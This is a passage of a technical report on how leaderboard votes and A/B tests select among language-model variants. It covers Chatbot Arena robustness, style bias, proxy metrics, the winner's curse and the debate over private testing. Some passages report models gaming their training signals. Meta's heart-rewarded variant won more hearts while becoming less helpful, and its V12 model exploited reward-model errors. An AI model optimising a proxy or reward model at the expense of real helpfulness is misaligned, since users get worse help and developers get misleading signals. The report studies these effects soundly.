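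Another test is how few votes need to be deleted to change the winner. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores. Deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

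| Leaderboard (human votes) | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was by far the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because experts judged its answers and its 80 questions were designed to distinguish between models. *ORAL*, another ICML 2026 paper, extended the test to adding and reversing votes, and found that targeted changes to less than 1% of the votes could replace the top model on Chatbot Arena and on six other datasets.

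These are worst cases, since deleting two votes at random would almost never change anything. The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. For a model with several thousand votes, deleting two upset losses raises the score by a fraction of a point, far less than the standard error. A developer choosing between those two models would have been choosing almost at random, but would have lost almost nothing by picking the worse one. Deliberate manipulation is different, because someone who can add votes can decide which of several close variants wins.

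### Random noise and shared taste

Some disagreement between voters is random and averages out, but habits shared by most voters affect every score in the same way however many people vote. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck a sample of Arena battles, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. Pairs of these experts agreed 79% to 90% of the time, while ordinary voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts have no correct answer. Ordinary voters agreed with the experts less often mostly because the voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

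Careless votes bring every win rate closer to 50%. In that sample, GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the ordinary votes, but the two experts preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. The gap between the models was 254 Arena points based on ordinary votes and 329 to 370 based on the experts' votes. If voters regularly miss factual errors, models are also penalized less for making them, and collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

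Style is the best-documented taste that voters share. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted Arena scores for answer length and formatting, the ranking changed. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. After controlling for which model wrote the answer and for the other features they measured, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary with 17% higher odds. For length, the figure was 8% in an estimate that controlled for formatting but not vocabulary.

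On the Arena scale, raising the odds by 11% adds 18 points, and raising them by 17% adds 27. The study can't establish that bold text itself causes those votes, but if it does, a variant that used one standard deviation more bold text in every answer would gain more than the entire spread assumed in the first case above. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th.

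By the definition used here, voters' liking for bold text is part of true quality, since it would still affect the score with unlimited votes. The bits that select for bold text therefore aren't lost to noise, though the developer may not want that selection. Suppose the true spread of 10 points comes from two independent sources, style with a standard deviation of 8 points and substance with 6 (variances add, and 64 + 36 = 100). At 3,000 votes per variant, the best of 27 gains 17 points, 11 from style and 6 from substance. The lower bound of 2.1 bits divides in the same proportion, into 1.3 bits for style and 0.7 for substance. With unlimited votes, the gains would rise to 13 points from style and 7 from substance, and style's share would still be 64%.

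The same calculation works for any trait. If a trait has a correlation c with the measured score, choosing the best of N raises the trait by c × E_N of its standard deviations on average. A single choice therefore changes a trait much only if the trait accounts for a noticeable part of the voting. If a tendency to flatter explained 10% of the variance in measured scores, its correlation would be 0.32, and the best of 27 would be 0.63 standard deviations more flattering than a typical variant. A shift that large takes at least 0.3 bits. If flattery explained only 1% of the variance, the increase would be 0.2 standard deviations.

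Leaderboard developers can reduce selection for a known taste by adjusting the scores. Arena does this by adding differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry fit, so that a model's score reflects how its answers would do against answers of the same style. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025. Arena has also tried adjusting for emoji and the sentiment of answers, and in July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy.

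Adjusting scores for length can remove credit for real quality, since a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that it measured ability better than the raw one. Adjustment also works only for features that someone has thought to measure. Arena's listed style features don't include agreement with the user, so a variant that wins votes by flattery would keep most of that advantage in the adjusted score.

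## How small effects reduce the bits in an A/B rollout

An A/B test records what users do instead of asking which answer they prefer, and on a large product it can include millions of users. But people use two versions of a product in almost the same way, which makes it hard to tell which is better. In the example below, choosing the best of five variants applies about 0.1 bits of selection to true quality with 50,000 users per variant and about 0.7 bits with a million, out of a maximum of 2.3 bits.

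### From users to a decision

An A/B test first assigns each user to a variant, using a hash function that turns the user's ID into an effectively random number. The same ID always gives the same number, so each user keeps one variant for the whole test. Deng, Li and Guo (2014) describe this procedure in *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation* and report that a visitor to Microsoft's search engine Bing was in fifteen or more tests at any time. Each group of users is an arm of the test, and the arm that keeps the current version is the control.

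The developer also needs a metric, a number it can compute for every user. A simple one is 1 if the user comes back within a week and 0 if not, so an arm's average is its return rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two metrics that Meta uses for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement breadth is how often the average user engages at all, and engagement depth is how much those who do engage use the product. Meta typically gives each arm 10% of the traffic and reads the result after a week.

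The measured effect is the difference between the two arms' averages. If V is the variance of the metric between users and each arm has n users, then

standard error = √(2V / n)

By convention, a measured effect is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A variant with no true effect would pass that threshold 5% of the time, including 2.5% of the time in the good direction. Under the usual rule, the developer releases a variant that passes in the good direction and otherwise keeps the current model.

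### How many users a test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size, and the industry standard is 80%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the number of users this takes. If the true effect is Δ, the measured effect lands above Δ minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so Δ must equal 2.8 standard errors. Putting this into the formula above and solving for n gives

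n = 2 × 2.8² × V / Δ² = 15.68 V / Δ² ≈ 16 V / Δ² users per arm

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, credit this rule to Lehr in 1992 and to van Belle.

Suppose 30% of users return within a week. A yes-or-no metric with rate p has variance p(1−p), which is 0.21 here. Detecting a change of 1 percentage point then takes about 34,000 users per arm, while detecting a change of 0.1 points takes 3.4 million.

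### Five variants, worked through

Suppose the return rate is that same 30%, and the true effects of a developer's variants are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. This shape is realistic because *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) reports that true effects typically center on zero, and fits normal curves to three testing programs at Netflix.

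With 50,000 users per arm, the standard error is 0.29 points, almost three times the true effects' standard deviation of 0.1 points. Reliability, the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from the true effects, is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.084) ≈ 0.11. With a million users per arm, it is 0.70. For five variants, the expected maximum of N normal draws (E_N) is 1.16, so the lower bound used for leaderboards becomes 0.98 bits times the reliability.

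| Users per arm | Standard error | Reliability | Average true gain | Bits, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 0.29 points | 0.11 | 0.04 points | 0.10 |
| 200,000 | 0.14 points | 0.32 | 0.07 points | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 points | 0.70 | 0.10 points | 0.69 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.02 points | 0.96 | 0.11 points | 0.94 |

The table assumes that each variant has its own control group. If all five variants share one control group in the same test, random variation in that group shifts all five measured effects equally, so it can't change which variant wins. This halves the noise variance. Reliability rises to 0.19 with 50,000 users and 0.83 with a million, and the bits rise to at least 0.19 and 0.81. Deng and colleagues describe a common design of this kind, where a first test screens two to five variants, occasionally ten, and a second compares the winner with the control.

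Users are limited, so testing more variants leaves fewer users for each. With 6 million users, a developer could assign a million each to five variants and a control, which would give at least 0.8 bits of selection. Testing 29 variants with 200,000 users each would give at least 1.4 bits, but testing 119 variants with 50,000 each would give only 0.9. The best number of variants is therefore between these extremes, if making variants is free.

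Requiring statistical significance reduces the selection that a test applies. In a test of a single variant with 50,000 users per arm, only 3% of variants would pass, and the decision would carry about 0.01 bits of information about the true effect. Releasing every variant with a positive measured effect would carry 0.05 bits. With a million users, the figures are 0.27 and 0.44 bits. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* makes a related criticism, that significance testing ignores what a company loses by not releasing a good variant. A strict threshold still makes sense where replacing the current model is expensive or a bad release would do a lot of harm.

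### How large real effects are

In the example, a typical effect of 0.1 points is a lift, or relative change, of about 0.3%. Large companies see similar lifts. According to *Power Analysis is Essential*, lifts are typically under 1% and rarely over 2 or 3%, and in thousands of tests at Microsoft they were rarely over 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search ranking over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total. The average successful test added 0.3%, which implies about 20 successes.

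Smaller companies have the same problem, and their tests include far fewer users. The 2,101 website tests in *Test & Roll* (2018) had a median effect of 0.1 percentage points and a median of 3,864 users per arm.

Some metrics are also much noisier than a return rate. *A nonparametric Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects in digital experimentation* (2014) describes a test of larger product images in which the standard deviation between users was about 1,000 times the estimated effect. By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect that small would take 16 million users per arm.

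The best recent evidence comes from *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026), which reports eight tests of four popular design changes, such as rounded buttons and faster pages. The median test had 2.4 million users. Even so, the tests had too little statistical power to detect effects on revenue per user or the share of users who buy something, so the researchers used clicks and additions to the shopping cart instead. Only three tests found a significant effect, two in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. All eight estimated effects were much smaller than those claimed earlier.

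The tests of rounded buttons show why purchases are hard to measure. Pooling three tests with 7.1 million users gave a lift of 0.21%, which wasn't significant. If that was the true effect, the test at SeaWorld Orlando had a 39% chance of detecting it, but the test at a Norwegian hardware chain had only a 6% chance, despite having over 2 million users. At SeaWorld, 47% of users clicked a button, while at the hardware chain only 5.4% added something to the cart. For a given lift, the number of users needed is proportional to (1−p)/p, where p is the share of users who take the measured action, and this ratio is more than 15 times as large at the hardware chain's rate.

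### How often a variant wins

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected the success rates that companies have reported, meaning the share of tested changes that each company believes were real improvements. The median reported rate is 10%, but the companies count in different ways, and nobody knows the true rates.

We convert these rates into bits by assuming that a change either has no effect or has exactly the effect the test is designed to detect. The last two columns show how much information a pass-or-fail decision carries about which is true.

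| Source | Success rate | Share of passes that are false, at 80% power | Bits per decision at 80% power | Bits per decision at 20% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

At a success rate of 10%, a perfect test would yield 0.47 bits per decision, and a standard test yields about half of that. A test with 20% power yields about a sixteenth, and more than half of the variants that pass it have no real effect.

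### Proxy metrics

Companies often choose by a proxy metric, one that responds faster or more clearly than the outcome they want. Netflix, for example, wants subscribers to stay for years but can't wait years for each test. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, derive how much a company gains on its real goal by releasing whatever improves a proxy. With their assumptions, the gain from choosing the best of N variants is

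gain on the goal = c × √(reliability of the proxy) × σ × E_N

Here c is the correlation between a variant's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the goal, and σ is the spread of true effects on the goal. Choosing variants by the proxy works better than choosing them by the goal itself if c² times the proxy's reliability is larger than the goal's reliability.

Suppose that, in the test with 50,000 users per arm, a proxy has a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 with the return rate. Choosing the best of five by the proxy applies at least 0.78 bits of selection. About 0.28 of those bits favor a higher return rate, nearly three times what the developer would get by choosing on the return rate directly. The other 0.50 favor changes that raise the proxy without bringing people back. Proxies are most useful in small tests, since with a million users per arm this one would give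 only 0.35 bits on the return rate, compared with 0.69 from measuring it directly.

The correlation c is easy to get wrong because a proxy can correlate strongly with the goal across users but poorly across variants. Chou and colleagues give the example of clickbait. People who click a lot tend to keep their subscriptions, but a change that only increases clicks doesn't make people stay.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with a language model, Meta AI. Users can put a heart on a response, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation across users, the kind of evidence that misleads in the clickbait example. Meta then trained three variants that differed only in how strongly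 training rewarded responses likely to get a heart.

In an A/B test, the variant with the strongest reward got 28% more hearts than the one with none. It also scored 16% lower on helpfulness and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because users often give hearts to friendly farewells, it used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses instead of 0.7%. A developer choosing by hearts alone would have released it. But the 28% increase was 0.028 percentage points, and even if more hearts caused users to stay, a rise that small would increase their odds of staying by about 0.02%.

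A well-chosen proxy can still greatly increase selection on the real goal. Chou and colleagues applied several release rules to 123 past Netflix tests and estimated that a rule using a better proxy would have raised the total gain on the real goal by about 33% (p-values of 0.07 to 0.09). Since the minimum number of bits grows with the square of the gain, a 33% larger gain corresponds to roughly 1.8 times as many bits on the goal from the same tests.

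### Guardrails and repeated looks

A guardrail metric can only block a release. Chou and colleagues give app crashes and customer service contacts as examples. Guardrails don't raise the maximum number of bits. With five variants and the option of keeping the current model, there are six possible outcomes, so the choice applies at most 2.6 bits of selection, whatever rules the developer uses.

Guardrails redirect some of the selection. Suppose a guardrail unrelated to the return rate rules out the worst of five variants, which applies up to 0.32 bits of selection against whatever the guardrail measures. With a million users per arm, selection on the return rate then falls from 0.69 to 0.54 bits, because only four variants remain to choose from.

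Small tests make guardrails weak, because guardrails block a harmful variant only if the test clearly detects the harm. With 50,000 users per arm, a guardrail that requires a statistically significant decline would catch a true drop of 0.3 percentage points in the return rate only 18% of the time.

Meta has an unusual guardrail that rejects variants of its character model if they score too well on a reward model, which is trained to predict what people prefer. The reward model favored one variant, V12, over its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but in the A/B test V12's engagement breadth barely changed and its engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now aim to keep the win rate below 65%.

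Checking the results repeatedly also changes the bit count. If a developer checks a test at five evenly spaced times and stops at the first significant result, a variant with no effect passes as an improvement about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%. At a success rate of 10%, more than 40% of the variants that pass would then be false positives, compared with 22% for a single check. Stopping early also bases the decision on fewer users.

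Some testing software corrects for this with "always-valid" p-values, which are meant to hold whenever someone checks the results. The choice of method can matter a lot. For the SeaWorld test, the standard analysis gave a p-value of 0.20 and the always-valid analysis gave 0.08.

### Published effects for language models

The largest published effects come from chat companions, where the model is most of the product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that rejected dull responses from GPT-J 6B, an early open model. In groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. At Meta, seven of eight successive character models improved engagement, raising breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

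Most of Meta's gains came from training, since each version had new data and a new round of training. If each release had depended only on the A/B test, a pass rate of seven in eight would mean that each decision applied at most 0.54 bits of selection.

Two of Meta's other tests are closer to a choice between variants, because the two models compared in each test started from the same checkpoint. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%. Training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. If variants typically differed by 1% of a 30% return rate, the spread would be 0.3 percentage points, three times the value assumed above. Choosing the best of five would then apply at least 0.5 bits with 50,000 users per arm and 0.9 bits with a million.

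Effects vary more where the model is only one part of a product. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that a new system for suggesting searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, raised seven-day retention by 3.73%. A search model in *SERM* (2026) raised 14-day retention by 0.036%, with a p-value of 0.028. Even if that increase is in percentage points, a test with a 30% return rate would need about 12.5 million users per arm to reach significance.

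Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users at the software company Cursor kept 2.3% more of the edits made by an updated coding model and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The paper gives no sample size or margin of error. The new model was also 10% faster, which may account for some of the improvement.

The margin of error matters even in very large tests. In Meta's test of hearts, each arm had a million prompts, but the 9.7% lift from the variant with the weaker reward was barely statistically significant. The true margin of error is probably wider than the published one, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

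Developers of general-purpose assistants don't seem to have published how much the true effects of variants in the same round differ, which is the most important number here. Meta's 1.5% is probably a high guess for these assistants, because companies are more likely to write up changes that worked and because people use assistants for work they would have to do anyway.

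## Why the winner's score overstates its quality

The variant that comes first is usually both better than average and lucky. In the earlier example of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and a true spread of 10 Arena points, the winner's measured score is on average 24 points above the mean. Of those points, 17 are real and the other 7 would disappear on average if the developer tested the variant again. This is the winner's curse, and anyone who judges the strength of selection by the measured lead will overestimate it.

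### Deriving the overstatement

A measured score is the true score plus a random error. These errors average out to zero across all variants. But a positive error helps a variant come first, so the winner's error is positive on average.

As before, σ is the spread of true quality within the batch, s is the standard error of a score, and both quality and noise are normally distributed. The measured scores have a standard deviation of T = √(σ² + s²), so the winner's measured lead is T × E_N on average. The reliability, σ²/T², is the share of that lead that is real, and the remaining share, s²/T², is error. Multiplying each share by the lead gives the earlier formula for the true gain in a new form, and one for the overstatement:

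true gain = (σ² / T) × E_N

overstatement = (s² / T) × E_N

The expected overstatement is therefore the noise variance divided by the standard deviation of the measured scores, times the expected maximum. Because σ² + s² = T², the true gain and the overstatement add up to the observed lead.

The table applies this to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. The last two columns convert a lead into the minimum number of bits needed to produce it. The formula, from the section on noisy votes, gives this minimum in nats as half the square of the lead, with the lead measured in units of σ.

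| Spread of true quality (σ) | Observed lead | True gain | Overstatement | Bits inferred from observed lead | Bits inferred from true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 points | 13 points | no limit | 0 |
| 3 points | 14 points | 3 points | 11 points | 16 | 0.5 |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 points | 7 points | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points | 3.2 | 2.6 |

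With a spread of 3 points, the observed lead seems to require 16 bits of selection, but choosing one of 27 variants can apply at most 4.8. The error is so large because the number of bits is proportional to the square of the lead. If only a fifth of the lead is real, the bit count is 25 times too high.

Someone who doesn't know σ might divide the lead by the standard deviation of the measured scores instead. That gives 2.9 bits in every row, including the top one, where the variants are identical, so there is nothing to select.

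The overstatement is largest when the variants are identical and shrinks as they become more different. It grows slowly as more variants are tested. With 100 variants instead of 27, both the overstatement and the true gain would be a quarter larger, so luck would account for the same share of the lead.

### The same effect in A/B tests

For an A/B test, s is the standard error of a measured effect. In the earlier example with five variants and 50,000 users per arm, the winner's measured effect on the return rate averages 0.36 percentage points, but its true effect averages 0.04. With a million users per arm, the averages are 0.14 and 0.10.

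Requiring statistical significance doesn't help. In a test of one variant with 50,000 users per arm, the measured effect must be at least 0.57 points to pass. The variants that pass have an average measured effect of 0.69 points but an average true effect of only 0.07. A strict threshold lets fewer variants through, but those that pass a small test needed a lot of luck.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, found this overstatement in real data. They took 1,026 tests by one product team, randomly split each test's users in half, and treated the second half as a repeat of the first. In the 168 tests where the first half gave a p-value below 0.1, the effect in the second half was typically closer to zero. The drop was larger in tests with fewer than 20 million users and smallest for the largest effects. The eight replications of popular design changes,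 which found much smaller effects than earlier tests had, fit the same pattern.

### The dispute over Arena scores

In 2025 Singh and colleagues argued that the winner's curse was distorting Arena's leaderboard. A developer could test many variants privately, release the one with the best score, and never disclose the other scores. The researchers supported their argument with simulations and two live tests.

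In the main simulation, the variants had an average true score of 1200, and the number tested rose from 0 to 50. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in two passages, but about 100 points from only 10 variants in another. The larger number is probably left over from an earlier simulation, because Arena criticized a gain of 100 points. Their slides from the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 don't include a number for the gain. The slides include another simulation, in which only one of two developers tests several variants. That developer's models are weaker on average, but its best one can still rank above the other developer's single entry.

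The live tests used Aya Vision, Cohere's family of image-and-text models. In one test, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling Arena that they were the same. In the other, they submitted two different variants that were both strong candidates for release. The numbers after each ± show how far Arena's confidence interval extends on each side of the score.

| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models in between |
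| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

The gap between the identical copies is unremarkable. Intervals that wide imply a standard error of about 11 points per score, so identical models would score at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. Even so, the best estimate for both copies is near 1060, and a developer who published only the higher score would have gained about 8 points and a few places without improving the model.

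Luck alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so the two variants of the larger model probably differed in quality. Subtracting the noise variance from the squared gap and halving the result gives a σ of about 24 points, well above the 3 and 10 points assumed in this report's examples. But one pair is very weak evidence for that estimate, and Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of what they obtained, so the gap may be larger than usual.

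### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, first answered on X that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which is meant to stop developers from just reporting their best result. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, objected that a developer could still submit dozens of models and publish only the top scorer, which rewards gaming the leaderboard and hides useful information about the rest. According to The Decoder, LMArena also argued that private testing is good if it helps developers make models that millions of people prefer.

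The fuller answer came in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It made several points about the size of the effect:

- The simulated gain depended on a variance that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, not on anything measured on Arena.
- In LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points, and this bias would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.
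- Any larger gain had to come from real differences between models, and helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.
- The confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. (LMArena gave slightly different numbers for them, 1069 ±27 and 1054 ±18/22.)

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing.

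Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives more detail on the 11 points. Arena used real votes to set up a simulation of identical submissions, so all of the gain was luck. Arena objects in the note that the original simulation mixed this luck with true differences between variants.

### Checking the numbers

For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the overstatement is s × E_N = 6.3 × 2.25, or about 14 points. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points because they used √(2 ln N) instead of the exact expected maximum. Arena's figure of 11 points is below both, and ties may explain the difference. With 35% ties, the standard error is 5.1 points and the formula gives 11.5, so Arena's figure is credible.

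Singh and colleagues' figure of 50 points is also plausible as an observed lead, but little of it is overstatement. A 50-point lead among 20 variants implies that their measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of their true scores would be about 26 points, and only 3 of the 50 points would be luck.

Their formula for bias with unequal variants has the same problem. It is √(σ² + s²) × √(2 ln N), which approximates the whole observed lead. For 50 variants and a σ of 20 points, they calculate a bias of about 56 points. The exact observed lead would be 47 points, of which 43 are true gain and 4 are overstatement. With unlimited votes, the remaining lead is the amount by which the best variant really is better, but they describe it as a bias that doesn't vanish.

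Arena is right that the simulation greatly exaggerates the bias in a score and that real differences between variants are not bias. However, Arena calls the effect of luck negligible in its technical note, and 11 points matter on a leaderboard where the top two models are 7 points apart. Singh and colleagues are right that private testing can change the ranking even when the variants are identical.

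Private testing can also give a real advantage that is unevenly distributed among developers. Suppose developer A's variants have an average true score of 1200 and developer B's have an average of 1215, both with a spread of 10 points. A tests 27 variants and B submits one. On average, A's winner has a measured score of 1224 and a true score of 1217, while B's model has 1215 for both. Voters would prefer A's model by 2 points, but the leaderboard shows a lead of 9. If B had also tested 27 variants, it would have stayed 15 points ahead.

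Arena also treats a higher score as an improvement in the model. But a gain that comes from voters' taste in formatting will persist however many new votes are collected, even though the model may not be more useful.

### Fresh votes

The simplest correction is to test the winner again. Votes cast after the choice can't have influenced it, so their errors average zero. Only the winner needs new votes. In the example with 27 variants, another 3,000 votes on the winner would add less than 4% to the number collected in the original test.

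In 2025, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Under the broader rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy of April 2026, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't give a number, and Arena's current version keeps the same wording.

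If the private votes stay in the score, new votes only dilute the overstatement. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of it remains, so 11 points become about 7. After 27,000 votes in total, about 1 point remains, well within the usual margin of error. If Arena counted only the new votes, the overstatement would disappear immediately, but a score based on 2,000 votes would have a standard error of about 8 points.

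A developer that can't get more data could use sample splitting, which means choosing the winner with half the votes and estimating its quality with the other half. This removes the bias but makes the choice worse. With 27 variants, a spread of 10 points and 3,000 votes each, choosing on half the votes lowers the true gain from 17 points to 15 and the minimum selection from 2.1 bits to 1.6. Choosing with all the votes and correcting the score afterwards makes more sense.

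### Shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects the score without new data by moving it toward the average of the batch:

estimated true score = mean + reliability × (measured score − mean)

Suppose five variants with 3,000 votes each score 1500, 1492, 1488, 1484 and 1476. Their mean is 1488 and the variance of their scores is 80. The noise variance at 3,000 votes is about 40, which leaves about 40 for the variance in true quality, so the reliability is 40/80 = 0.5. The winner scored 12 points above the mean, and multiplying by the reliability gives an estimated true lead of 6 points. The best estimate of its true score is therefore 1494, with a 95% range of about ±9 points if the mean and the variances are correct.

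The same calculation gives the strength of selection. For five variants, the lower bound is 0.98 bits times the reliability, so this choice applies at least about 0.5 bits of selection.

Shrinkage can change the variants' order only if they have different numbers of votes. If the variant with 1500 points had only 1,000 votes, its noise variance would be about 120 and its reliability 0.25, so its estimated true score would be 1491. A variant with 1496 points from 3,000 votes would then rank slightly higher, at 1492.

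The estimate of σ is the weak point, because even five identical variants would have scores at least this spread out about 9% of the time. A developer can improve the estimate by combining many past batches, as companies do with their records of old A/B tests.

The true effects may also not follow a normal distribution. Deng and colleagues use a more general rule, Tweedie's formula:

estimated true score = x + s² × (d/dx) ln f(x)

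Here x is the measured score and f is the density of measured scores over all variants. Above the peak, scores become rarer as x rises, so the slope is negative and the estimate falls below x. For a normal distribution, this gives the same result as the simpler formula. With a heavier tail, the slope flattens and exceptional variants need less correction, which matches what Deng and colleagues saw in their split tests.

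Meta's method, described in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), builds in this behaviour. It estimates a variance τ for true effects from past tests, then replaces τ with (d² + τ)/4 when it calculates the reliability for a new test with measured lead d. In the example above, where τ is 40, the winner's estimated lead would be 6.4 points instead of 6. A variant with a measured lead of 40 points would have an estimated lead of about 36, compared with 20 under ordinary shrinkage.

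Mudd and colleagues tried this on 167 tests that Meta had repeated with new users. Without correction, the measured effect differed from the repeat by 0.128 percentage points on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the difference to 0.112 points, and the hybrid method reduced it to 0.101, which is 21% less than with no correction. Some difference would remain even with a perfect correction, because the repeats are noisy too.

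They also show that shrinkage fully corrects for selection if the assumed distribution of true effects is right and each test is of a different change. Shrinkage fails if someone tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the successful results. Submitting identical copies of a model to a leaderboard is an example, and the remedy is to pool the votes for all the copies.

An outside observer can't make either correction for a privately tested model. Shrinking the winner's score requires the mean and spread of the batch, and Arena publishes neither. Willison's complaint about hidden scores therefore matters even if the bias is only a few points. The observer wouldn't need to know how many variants the developer tested. If the variants are independent and their mean and spread are known, a variant with a given measured score has the same expected true score whether it was the best of 2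 or the best of 50.

### Which correction to use

The best correction depends on what the developer wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of overstatement. One is the winner's measured score minus its own true quality, which is the kind this section has discussed. The other is the winner's measured score minus the true quality of the best variant in the batch, which may not be the winner. The two differ by the regret, the quality lost by choosing the wrong variant.

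With 27 variants, 3,000 votes each and a spread of 10 points, the winner's measured lead is 23.7 points, its true lead is 16.9, and the best variant's true lead is 20.0. The winner's score is therefore 6.8 points above its true quality, but only 3.7 points above the best variant's. The remaining 3.1 points are the regret, which is the difference in true quality between the best variant and the winner. Correcting the score can't recover those points, because the developer has still released the same variant.

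Berman and colleagues compared the available methods in simulations, mostly with two variants and 20 to 100 users in total, and repeated each setting 20,000 times. They also ran a version calibrated to real tests on the platform Optimizely. Their recommendations for reducing bias and regret were:

| True difference between variants | To estimate the winner's own quality | To estimate the best variant's quality | To choose a variant |
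| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Doesn't matter |
| 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Highest measured score |
| 0.8 standard deviations | No correction | No correction | Highest measured score |
| Optimizely data | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting or shrinkage | Highest measured score |

Cross-fitting does sample splitting twice, swapping the roles of the two halves, and averages the results. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing data to estimate how much luck tends to raise the top score. The standard deviations in the table are for individual users' outcomes.

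The best method depended on the purpose. On the Optimizely data, Berman and colleagues found that shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error, a measure that penalises random error as well as bias. For confidence intervals on the same data, they recommended a new method of their own.

Two Arena variants that are 10 points apart, with 3,000 votes each, are about as hard to tell apart as the variants in the 0.2 standard deviation case with 100 users, because the true difference in both cases is about one standard error. The recommendations for 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations therefore apply to close variants on Arena.

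## How many variants developers screen in a year, and how rounds add up

A developer who picks the best of a few dozen variants every two months, and runs some A/B tests in between, probably applies about 20 bits of selection a year after accounting for noise, out of a maximum of about 50. The estimate depends on how many variants compete in each round (one cycle of making variants, scoring them and choosing one) and, much more, on how many rounds in a year build on one another. Developers rarely publish either number.

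### Published counts

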